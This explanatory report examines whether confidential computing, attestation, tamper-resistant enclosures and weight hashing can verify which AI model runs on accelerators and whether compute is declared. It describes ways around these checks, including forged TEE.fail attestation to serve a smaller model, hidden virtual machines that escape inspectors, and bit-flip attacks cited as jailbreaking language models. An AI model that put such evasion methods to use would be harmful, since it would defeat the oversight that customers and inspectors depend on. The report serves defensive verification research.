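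In a synthetic test, producing the next word fragment for each of eight requests took about 181 submissions from the CPU to the GPU. This step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when the CPU made the submissions one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted the whole sequence at once as a CUDA graph. The arithmetic inside the GPU took almost no extra time.

The 30 to 40% losses have a related cause. Inference software normally copies each new word fragment back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, an unmodified version of SGLang, a common inference program, had to wait for each copy to finish and lost 34 to 39% of its throughput with an 8-billion-weight model. A version patched to make the copy on a separate thread had a loss close to zero in most tests, but those tests used a different model.

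Patches can't remove the cost of encrypting NVLink, which depends on how much the GPUs have to exchange.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% in most tests |
| One GPU, unpatched SGLang | 34 to 39% |
| Four GPUs, answers of about 2,000 word fragments | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of about 2,000 word fragments | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 word fragments | 14% |
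| Eight-GPU training | 11 to 13% |
| Eight-GPU training with 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |

Short answers have a higher relative overhead because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and a short answer leaves little later work to spread it over. The paper's summary figure for training excludes the 24% result, and the paper recommends 16-bit arithmetic instead.

Loading the model also takes longer. In one test, data moved from the CPU to a GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 outside confidential mode. If eight GPUs shared the 810-gigabyte model and loaded at these rates in parallel, loading would take about 29 seconds instead of two. Another test in the same paper reached about 10 gigabytes per second, so this is a rough estimate. The delay occurs only at startup because the weights then stay in HBM.

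Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits from a low figure. But their paired runs are a good design, and they publish the unflattering results too. NVIDIA, which has the same kind of interest, found similar losses of 1 to 7.5% in its own test on B300 GPUs. An independent replication would be useful.

The benchmark measures the protection's performance overhead, assuming that the protection works. It doesn't test any security property, and it doesn't measure attestation, startup or inference that spans several servers. The last omission could matter for the largest deployments, because confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card, so data has to pass through the CPU on each side.

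### Anthropic's design as a worked example

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) describes how the AI developer Anthropic might protect its models and its customers' data on accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. The design divides the inference server into a large part that nobody needs to trust and a small program, the loader, that handles everything secret. Anthropic presented the design as early work that might change before it became a product.

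The loader runs in its own virtual machine, which the hypervisor separates from the rest of the server. A TPM measures each stage of its startup. A key server checks these measurements and releases the keys if the loader and its settings are approved. The loader can then decrypt the weights and send them to the accelerator.

A customer's request arrives encrypted. One server decrypts it, splits the text into word fragments and encrypts it again. The main inference server schedules the request but can't read it. The loader decrypts it, runs the model on the accelerator and encrypts the answer before passing it back. This lets engineers change most of the inference software often without affecting who can read the data.

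Unlike NVIDIA's chain, this one includes no report from the accelerator. Anthropic says the features for sharing encrypted memory between a CPU and an accelerator were not yet well established, and that it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor. A malicious cloud provider could therefore defeat the design, whereas NVIDIA's chain is meant to remove the need to trust the hypervisor. Anthropic calls on chip designers to add a root of trust to their accelerators so that fewer parts need to be trusted.

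The design protects secrets well but reveals little about which model is running. The loader works with any model architecture, so its measurement would be the same whether it held the large model or the small one. It also accepts any program signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. This rule is sensible for Anthropic, but a customer who suspects it of serving a smaller model would learn only that an approved loader was running programs that Anthropic approved. To support claim 1, the loader would also have to report a hash of the weights.

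The customer would also have to know what the loader does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model's owner builds the trusted program, customers can't be sure that the owner didn't add something to it. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which outsiders compile the published source code and check that they get an identical program. Verifiers also need to reject old versions. Otherwise, an attacker could start a retired program with a known flaw, pass attestation, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.

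Anthropic was also considering letting other parties validate the code and run their own key servers. An outside body could then withhold a key until it had approved the loader, giving it some control over what runs.

### Why one honest job doesn't exclude another

Everything so far concerns one virtual machine and the GPUs attached to it. Claim 4, that the machine ran nothing else, is much harder to support because the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole" in using attestation to verify AI agreements. The second virtual machine could hold a different model or leave out all the monitoring. The first can't detect it because TEEs isolate their contents from each other, so the first one's report would still be valid and complete, but only about itself.

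The hidden job could also run at a different time, because the host can detach a GPU from one virtual machine and give it to another. An inspector who received good reports at nine and eleven wouldn't know what the GPU did in between, unless the evidence also showed an unbroken session.

Even a small undeclared share of a data centre can perform a lot of computation. Gloria Z considers 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If the operator declares 99% of them, the other 100 together perform 10^17 operations per second. A proposed treaty from the same institute sets a strict threshold at 10^24 operations, which the undeclared GPUs would reach in about 116 days at full speed. Real training runs don't reach full speed, so it would take longer, but an inspector would still have to find very small gaps in the declaration.

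An inspector could start by requiring a report from every GPU in the building. Each GPU has a unique key, so the operator couldn't count one chip twice. But the inspector would need a complete list of the chips, and each chip's reports would have to cover all of its time. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode also makes activity harder to measure, because it disables NVIDIA's detailed kernel profiling, which could leak secrets. Operators can still record power use and network traffic outside the TEE, and proposed guarantee processors would account for activity from beside the accelerator.

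### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already attests GPUs repeatedly, as part of monitoring large groups of them for faults, overheating and wasted capacity. A small open-source program on each server collects the data and sends it to NVIDIA. Daily or on demand, NVIDIA checks each GPU's signed firmware measurements against its own reference values.

The service was optional when NVIDIA first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use it. The purpose is export control. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports from NVIDIA's announcement that customers will use the tool to "verify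 the identity and location of their products" in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

A GPU's identity is easier to establish than its location, because the GPU can sign with a key that NVIDIA put there. The signature doesn't show where the chip is, so location requires other evidence. NVIDIA gave neither a start date for the requirement nor the exact method for checking location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also hasn't disclosed penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It plans to keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

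The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attestation works only on the last two. For an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, the monitoring data comes from software on a server that the neocloud controls, without the signed firmware check. On the newer chips, a daily check can catch altered firmware. The check doesn't cover the model, so a GPU in an approved country passes whether it serves a small chatbot or trains a model that its owner never declared.

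## Do the guarantees hold against someone who owns the machine?

A remote verifier can't check everything an attestation report depends on. It has to trust the manufacturer's signing keys, the design of the chip, the factory, the firmware, the service that publishes reference values, and the physical security of the machine, and a failure in any one of these is enough to let an owner cheat.

### What an attestation asks the verifier to trust

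Someone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign a report about software that the chip never ran. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive this key. A copy of the secret kept by the manufacturer would allow the same forgery. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep such root keys and that a government could order the companies to hand them over. The author admits that this is speculation.

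A flaw in the chip's design can have the same effect even if nobody steals a key. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud host could read and change the protected memory of virtual machines on AMD processors and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access.

The factory is harder to check than the design. A dishonest factory could add a circuit that leaks secrets, or copy each device's key while installing it. Either chip would still pass attestation, because the manufacturer's certificate authenticates the key but provides no evidence about the circuits around it.

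Even firmware signed by the manufacturer is a risk, because it can contain bugs. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD acknowledges a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, the part of the chip that its TEE depends on. AMD released fixes in December 2025, although it considers physical attacks outside its responsibility.

The owner may also be able to defeat locks that the manufacturer built into the hardware. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, a researcher wrote to fuses that NVIDIA had locked on a card she had, and enabled memory that the company had disabled. This is one person's account, and the chip predates NVIDIA's confidential computing. It doesn't show that anyone can read an H100's identity key, but it's a reason not to assume that fuses are secure against an owner.

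If a reference-value service lists malicious firmware as approved, every verifier that relies on the service will accept it. A legitimate GPU can also fail attestation. NVIDIA warns that a legitimate repair, which permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, changes a Hopper GPU's measurements. Older drivers don't account for the change, so the repaired GPU fails. Treating every failure as cheating would mean accusing honest owners, but a verifier that gets used to ignoring failures could miss a real attack.

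### Physical attacks on server TEEs

Server TEEs encrypt the memory outside the CPU because someone could tap the connection between them. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that tapping it required an expensive laboratory, and a 2020 paper put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports tapping it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

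Theirs is one of four such attacks that researchers published between September 2025 and September 2026. All four use an interposer, a small device that sits between the CPU and its memory. The table's details of WireTap come from the Ritual employee's essay, and those of Battering RAM come mainly from KU Leuven, the university where some of its discoverers work. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent attack.

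| Attack | Systems affected | Access and stated cost | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory | Physical access; under $1,000 and under 45 minutes | A signing key, and with it forged SGX reports |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard; under 50 euros | Access to protected memory |
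| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, and keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the server; "low-cost", installed in minutes | Interference with protected virtual machines, and forged TDX reports |

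The attacks require control of the operating system, which an owner already has. They are also quick. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack, while the Ritual employee's essay puts it at about 15 minutes. According to Goodin, one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase and can be disconnected afterwards.

TEE.fail is the most important of the four for AI models, because it also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that had the highest trust status, which let them sign reports for any software on any computer. They also passed off a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Goodin explains that this worked because the GPU's report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine. They then ran the front end of a language model without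 any TEE protection and used a forged Intel report and the other computer's GPU report to pass the check.

A provider that owns its servers could use this to deceive its customers. It could advertise the 405-billion-weight model, forge a CPU report containing that model's hash, attach a genuine report from someone else's GPU, and serve the 70-billion version. The customer would receive the same evidence as from an honest provider. Claim 1, that the right weights were loaded, would fail, and so would everything the customer had inferred from the audited software.

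The attack didn't extract a key from a GPU or read its HBM. Gu and colleagues consider probing HBM inside the chip package difficult and highly likely to destroy the chip. But an owner who can forge the CPU's report doesn't need to attack the GPU, because only the CPU's report identifies the software that controls the GPU.

### Why the manufacturers haven't fixed it

The weakness is in the circuit that encrypts the CPU's memory. On these servers, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The circuit also doesn't check whether data is current, so old data still looks valid. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

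Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, protected data more strongly but covered only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Server versions have to protect up to a terabyte, and Intel gave up the stronger scheme to reach that size. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't repair the encryption circuit in existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the personal-computer version, partly for performance reasons. The paper considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

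Intel and AMD both say their TEEs don't promise protection against attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommends an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists those same processor generations among those TEE.fail applies to. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in total cost of ownership. NVIDIA told him that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

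The companies' position is consistent with their published threat models, but they have been less careful in their marketing. Goodin quotes an NVIDIA claim that its confidential computing protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". A buyer who read only that claim could reasonably feel misled.

### Can the verifier find out who has the machine?

One defence against attacks that need physical access is to accept only machines in well-guarded buildings. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. An outsider would have great difficulty reaching a server there.

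An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the server is. According to the essay, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server can run the same firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's cloud.

A client can also check a legitimate server but end up sending its data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports this attack on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

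Intel proposes to address the location problem with the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement from an operator that it controls a particular CPU. Resetting the CPU gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but Intel hadn't released the necessary tools when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Proof of Cloud, a project by several companies that use TEEs, instead sends people to confirm that a provider has the hardware it claims. This works even if the operator won't sign anything, but checking every CPU by hand doesn't scale.

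Endorsements are useful to a customer whose provider rents servers from a large cloud company, because that company has little reason to help the provider cheat. They are much less useful when the provider owns the building, because the promise that nobody has tampered with the machine then comes from the party under suspicion. The same problem arises in an agreement between governments, since a state can order the guards to let its technicians in.

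### Seals, meshes and keys made from the enclosure

If the verifier can't trust whoever controls the building, it can ask for a protective enclosure around the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes such an enclosure for AI accelerators, together with a guarantee processor, a small auditable chip that would monitor the accelerator.

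The simplest kind of protection is tamper-evident. Inspectors put seals on the equipment and return later to check whether anyone has broken them, often with camera surveillance in the meantime. Nuclear inspectors already use both seals and cameras. Some older seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat them across a large share of a data centre without detection.

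Inspecting a small random sample of accelerators can be enough to detect tampering. Suppose an owner tampers with 100 of 10,000 accelerators, and an inspector examines 300 at random. If tampering always leaves a mark, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered machines. If the owner can perfectly restore half of the seals it breaks, the chance is still about 78%.

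The same inspection is much less likely to catch a provider who wants to deceive customers, because the provider might need to extract a key from only one machine. The inspection would have a 3% chance of finding that machine. An inspector who counts chips is better off, because every undeclared accelerator needs its own identity in the count and a stolen key supplies only one identity.

A tamper-responsive enclosure is designed to detect a breach as it happens. Its wall contains a mesh of fine conductors, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement and triggers the enclosure's tamper response. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. A battery keeps these protections running if someone unplugs the machine.

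Protection against physical tampering exists for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 physical rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers disclose little about how the defences work, so outsiders have few ways to judge them.

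A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for a battery. It measures small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce exactly and turns them into a secret key. If the measurements come from a mesh in the enclosure wall, cutting the wall destroys the information needed to recreate the key. Without the key, the device can't sign reports or decrypt its data.

Generating the key from the PUF may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within milliseconds, so a fast attack might succeed before the next measurement. An attacker might also read the key from ordinary circuits while the device is using it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

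The accelerator might also still be useful to a thief or a dishonest owner after the key is lost. The designer could encrypt the firmware so that the chip can't start without the PUF key. But if one of the manufacturer's employees leaked an unencrypted copy, owners could use it on every chip they had opened.

### What should happen after a breach

How an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on its purpose. If it protects secrets, such as the weights or a signing key, it should erase them. Each device can also send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors can investigate any device that stops sending it.

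Erasing keys doesn't enforce an owner's promise not to use the chip in a certain way. The owner could break open the enclosure, lose the keys, and still use the bare accelerator for the forbidden work. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently. Manufacturers could add charged capacitors to existing designs to send a destructive voltage through the chip. They could also change the chip itself to include antifuses, tiny connections that can close but never open again, and closing enough of them would stop the chip from working. Petrie and Aarne also discuss a more experimental idea, nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn the chip's surface.

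False alarms are expensive when they permanently destroy the chip. If each accelerator's sensors gave one false alarm per century, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would lose about 100 working chips a year. Tamper evidence is cheaper, and Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for an inspector who only needs to find out about violations.

They think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the effort required per device is hard to estimate. That effort matters because an attack that takes a specialist team a month per chip might be acceptable to a state that wants one signing key, but not to one that wants to free 10,000 accelerators from monitoring.

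### Why an accelerator is hard to enclose

A cryptographic card can sit inside a sealed case because it produces little heat. A card that takes all its power from a standard PCIe slot can use at most 75 watts. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator dissipates up to 1,200 watts, and all that heat has to cross the security barrier.

Designers could place the barrier between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it raised the chip's temperature by only a hundredth of a degree for each watt passing through it, a 75-watt card would run less than one degree hotter, but the accelerator would run 12 degrees hotter.

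Alternatively, the enclosure could contain both the chip and its cooler, but then the coolant has to get in and out. Air cooling needs openings, and an attacker could put a tool through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that lets air through but has no straight path inside, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. The radio approach is at an early stage, since the tests they cite used only metal probes.

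Liquid cooling makes smaller openings possible. The pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar porous barrier. In another design, the liquid circulates in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passes its heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger at the wall.

### A chip, a tray or a rack

An enclosure can surround one chip, a server tray with several accelerators, or a whole rack. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, for example, has 72 GPUs, with four in each tray. The table below compares the three sizes, assuming that each accelerator draws 1,200 watts and, for illustration, has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year.

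| Enclosure | Accelerators inside | Heat from the accelerators | Chance that at least one needs repair in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | 5% |
| Tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | 19% |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | 98% |

A chip-level enclosure gives an attacker the least surface to work on. Tampering with the circuits inside would probably require equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and modifies chips at microscopic scale. The manufacturer can also add the enclosure before the chip passes through other hands. The main drawback is that it requires close cooperation with the manufacturer and has to fit each type of chip. Data also leaves the protected area whenever it goes to another accelerator, so the chip should encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's NVLink connections would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

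A rack-level enclosure is easier to build because it can follow standard dimensions and doesn't depend on how each chip works. It also keeps the connections between its accelerators inside. But someone who breaks in once reaches all 72 accelerators. At the assumed repair rate, three or four of them would need repair each year, and each one would mean either opening the enclosure or leaving a broken chip inside.

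An operator could include spare accelerators and switch off any that fail. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is easier when central switches connect all the accelerators, as in the NVL72, than in the grid Google uses for its TPUs, where one failed chip complicates the routes between its neighbours.

A tray is a compromise between the two. It still has standard dimensions, and a breach exposes only a few accelerators, but traffic between trays needs encryption. Enclosures can also be nested. Putting individually enclosed chips inside a locked rack would make it harder to bring an ion beam, or even a soldering iron, close enough to use.

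### If the manufacturer can't be trusted

An enclosure keeps the owner out, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor built in before it was sealed, and it may even make the backdoor harder to find. This matters most between rival countries, where one side may suspect that the other's chips contain a way to spy on it or shut it down.

One answer is to publish the design of the root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for a root-of-trust block that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. OpenTitan, which Google started and the non-profit lowRISC maintains, offers open designs for both a complete security chip and a block for larger chips.

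Publishing a design lets outsiders look for flaws and backdoors. By contrast, Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's sources are inconsistent even about which part of a Hopper GPU performs attestation. A company talk attributed the job to one internal processor, and the patents attributed it to another.

Still, an open root of trust covers only a small part of an accelerator. The matrix units, memory controllers and most of the firmware around it can remain secret, and a flaw there could let an attacker bypass a sound Caliptra block. The published design also doesn't show what the factory made, or whether the factory kept a copy of each key.

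Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own table of the chips' public keys. Anyone could then compare the tables, so a manufacturer couldn't quietly add false devices to the list of genuine keys. Comparing tables wouldn't reveal a copied private key, because its public key would be on the list legitimately.

To check what the factory made, inspectors could choose chips at random, scan them and compare the images with the published design. This has a good chance of finding an extra circuit if every chip contains it, but a few altered chips would be much harder to find. If 10 chips in a batch of 10,000 had a backdoor and inspectors scanned 100, they would miss all 10 about 90% of the time. Inspectors could also miss changes that leave the visible wiring intact, such as different doping in a few transistors.

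Detailed scans usually destroy the chip, so the chips inspectors examine aren't the ones that go into service. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research programme for open security hardware, plans to use IRIS, which photographs chips with infrared light without damaging them. Infrared images are too coarse to show individual transistors in a modern chip, though they can reveal larger changes in its layout. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the initiative's hardware as years from production.

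Reprogrammable logic makes it harder for a manufacturer to plan a backdoor. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of many similar blocks that the user connects after manufacture. A guarantee processor built on an FPGA would have a public configuration that anyone could audit, and the chip's regular structure makes unexpected circuits easier to spot. The user can also choose among different configurations that do the same job, so the manufacturer can't know in advance which block will handle a key. The manufacturer could still tamper with the parts that every configuration needs, such as the circuit that loads the configuration. FPGAs are slower than dedicated chips, so this approach suits a small monitoring processor better than the accelerator.

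The remaining proposal is to buy three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, give them the same instructions and compare their outputs. If one output differs, the system uses the one the other two share. This detects a backdoor that changes one processor's answer, even if nobody knows where the backdoor is. It fails if two processors share a flaw, which is more likely if they use the same published design or come from the same factory.

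Voting also can't stop a compromised processor from leaking secrets while giving correct answers. Petrie and Aarne add that using more suppliers gives more of them an opportunity to sabotage the accelerator. If the accelerator sends the three processors a false record of its work, all three will give the same wrong answer, even if none is compromised.

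## Can a chip check its weights while the model runs?

A sealed enclosure keeps tools away from an accelerator, but the weights inside can still change. Accelerator memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and a stray particle or a faulty cell can turn a 1 into a 0. An attacker can also use software to flip bits deliberately, even in parts of the memory where the software has no permission to write.

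Security researchers call the deliberate version Rowhammer. A program accesses some rows of memory cells so often that charge leaks from the rows beside them. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first attack of this kind on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, the memory in many workstation cards. The attack reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. According to the project's website, a single flipped bit cut the accuracy of each of the five image-recognition models tested to below 1%.

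One bit can do so much damage because computers usually store a weight in a form of scientific notation, in which some bits give the exponent. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, and the error carries into every later layer.

A provider would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong, so smaller changes in behavior are more worrying. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that jailbroke language models with at most 25 targeted bit flips, so that they answered requests they should have refused. A model altered in this way might still handle ordinary requests normally.

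The attacks have improved quickly. On an A6000 workstation GPU with error correction switched off, GPUHammer caused about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. About a year later, Lin and colleagues caused more than 114,000 on the same type of GPU, and over 377,000 on an A5000. The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the GPU, so another customer sharing it could attempt the attack. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the GPUs with HBM that they tested, so data-centre accelerators look safer for now.

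Anyone who controls the driver or the inference program doesn't need Rowhammer at all, because the memory treats their changes as ordinary writes.

### What error-correcting memory catches

Many GPUs have error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores a few extra bits with the data. On the GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, ECC apparently adds one byte to every 16. It can correct any single flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect any two. If three or more bits flip, ECC may change the wrong bit and pass on bad data without a warning. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

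This works well against random faults, which rarely hit the same 16 bytes several times at once. NVIDIA also recommends ECC as a defence against Rowhammer, but Lin and colleagues show that it isn't enough. In the parts of memory they examined on four GPUs, they found 387 places where two bits flipped together and two places where three did.

With ECC switched on, their attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The attack also caused a triple bit flip that ECC didn't detect, and Lin and colleagues used it to take control of the host computer. When ECC did detect an error, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which could use the corrupted data in the meantime.

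An administrator can watch the number of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may be a sign of an attack. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

Stronger error-correcting codes (ECC) would make Rowhammer attacks harder, but they wouldn't stop someone who can write to the memory from changing the weights. ECC uses no secret key, and the memory controller calculates a matching code whenever software writes new data. If a provider overwrites the advertised model with a smaller one, every code will be correct.

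### Hashing the weights again on the GPU

A hash would reveal the overwrite if someone computes it again after the model has loaded and compares it with the original hash. To compute it on the CPU, the system would have to move 70 gigabytes back across the PCIe bus for each check, so it makes more sense to compute it on the GPU.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built *Sentry*, a system that checks a model's weights while the model runs. They report that it checks models up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. It can produce a single hash for the model or a separate one for each layer. Sentry protects against tampering before the weights reach GPU memory, but not against later changes. It also assumes that the person running the check is honest, which a customer can't assume if they suspect the provider of cheating.

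The framework from Spoczynski and Melara at Intel Labs is more ambitious. It is meant to detect changes to GPU memory during a run by repeating the hash at regular intervals. However, their table of capabilities lists only the faster hashing and the integration with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, as available now. It lists hardware attestation and "tamper-proof verification" as future features that depend on TDX Connect, Intel's extension of its protected virtual machines to accelerators. Until those features are available, the verifier has to trust the software that runs the check, because no hardware attests to the result.

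It's also hard to tell how fast the framework is. The paper says that GPU hashing cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere claims less than a millisecond per gigabyte. But its performance results section is empty, and it reports no measured speed-up elsewhere. The second figure would require hashing more than a terabyte per second. A GPU can read its memory that fast, but it would also have to compute SHA-256, which puts each 64-byte block through 64 rounds of many instructions each.

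Spoczynski and Melara's estimates of the CPU's speed don't agree either. They give several minutes for 100 gigabytes, but also 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Gan and Ghodsi report that a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. If each weight takes up four bytes, that is up to about seven minutes per 100 gigabytes, which supports the slower estimate. The choice of hash function and processor may explain the difference, but any claimed speed-up depends heavily on the CPU figure used as the baseline.

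In Spoczynski and Melara's sample code, the loader reads the model file, hashes it on the GPU, and then reads the file from disk again to load the model. Someone could change the file between the two reads, which is the kind of gap between check and use that the design is meant to close. The listing is abbreviated, and a finished product might fix this. Their method for models that don't fit in GPU memory has a similar problem. It loads one piece, hashes it, deletes it and loads the next, so the copy that passes the check isn't the copy that runs. They also propose having each GPU hash its own share of the weights, which avoids this problem.

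### How much checking is enough?

Suppose a model takes up 70 gigabytes and the accelerator can read its memory at three terabytes per second. Reading all the weights once then takes at least 23 milliseconds, so a full check every 10 seconds would use about 0.23% of the memory bandwidth. The GPU would also have to hash the weights. If it could hash one terabyte per second, each check would take 70 milliseconds, or 0.7% of the GPU's time.

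This adds little overhead, but it leaves 10 seconds between checks. Each forward pass also reads the weights once, so the accelerator could make up to 430 passes in that time. If it served 100 customers at once, it could generate 43,000 word fragments with altered weights before the next check began.

Checking at random times makes it riskier for an attacker to swap weights in and out between checks. If the weights are wrong a tenth of the time, each instantaneous check has a 10% chance of catching the swap, and 44 checks together have a 99% chance. This works only if the attacker can't tell when a check is about to start, and software that controls the GPU probably could.

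The verifier could also check a random sample of blocks. If 1% of the blocks are altered, checking 459 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one altered block, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 459 times is just under 0.01. For large models, the required sample size hardly depends on model size. The table assumes four-kilobyte blocks, so the 70-gigabyte model has about 17 million of them.

| Altered blocks | Share of blocks to check for a 99% chance of detection | Weights to read |
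|---|---|---|
| 1% of all blocks | 459 blocks in total | 1.9 megabytes |
| 25 blocks | 17% | 12 gigabytes |
| 1 block | 99% | 69 gigabytes |

Sampling is therefore very good at catching a provider who has replaced the model. A smaller model or a quantized copy would change almost every block, so one sample would usually be enough. Sampling is much worse at catching someone who has flipped 25 carefully chosen bits, and a verifier who needs to detect that might as well read every block.

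Neither method catches an operator who leaves the advertised model in memory and runs another one stored beside it. The operator could also change the checking program so that it returns a stored result. For a verifier who doesn't trust the operator, repeated hashing is only as trustworthy as the attestation of the program that does the hashing.

### Checking each block as the chip reads it

A memory integrity engine closes the gap between checks by examining data every time the chip reads it. The engine is a circuit on the accelerator die, between the memory controller and the compute units, and it holds a secret key that never leaves the chip.

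1. When the chip writes a block of data to memory, the engine computes a message authentication code (MAC) from the block, its address and a version number. It stores the MAC in memory too.
2. When the chip reads the block, the engine computes the MAC again and compares it with the stored one.
3. If they differ, the engine raises an alarm, and the chip can stop before it releases a result.

Someone who changes even one bit of the memory without going through the engine can't produce the right MAC, because they don't have the key. Lin and colleagues list this kind of integrity protection among the defences that could stop their attack. The engine can work alongside ECC, which repairs ordinary faults first so that they don't cause the MAC check to fail.

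Including the address prevents an attacker from moving a valid block elsewhere. The engine raises the version number with every write, which prevents the attacker from replaying an old block with its old MAC.

But the version numbers need protection too. A chip with billions of bytes of memory has too many version numbers to store on the chip itself, and if they're in ordinary memory, an attacker can replay an old number along with the old block. The usual solution is a tree of counters. Suppose the memory has four blocks, A, B, C and D, each with a counter as its version number. One parent counter protects the counters of A and B, another protects those of C and D, and a single root counter on the chip protects both parents. Writing to C raises C's counter, its parent and the root. To replay an old version of C, an attacker would have to restore the old values of all three, but can't change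 the root because it's stored on the chip.

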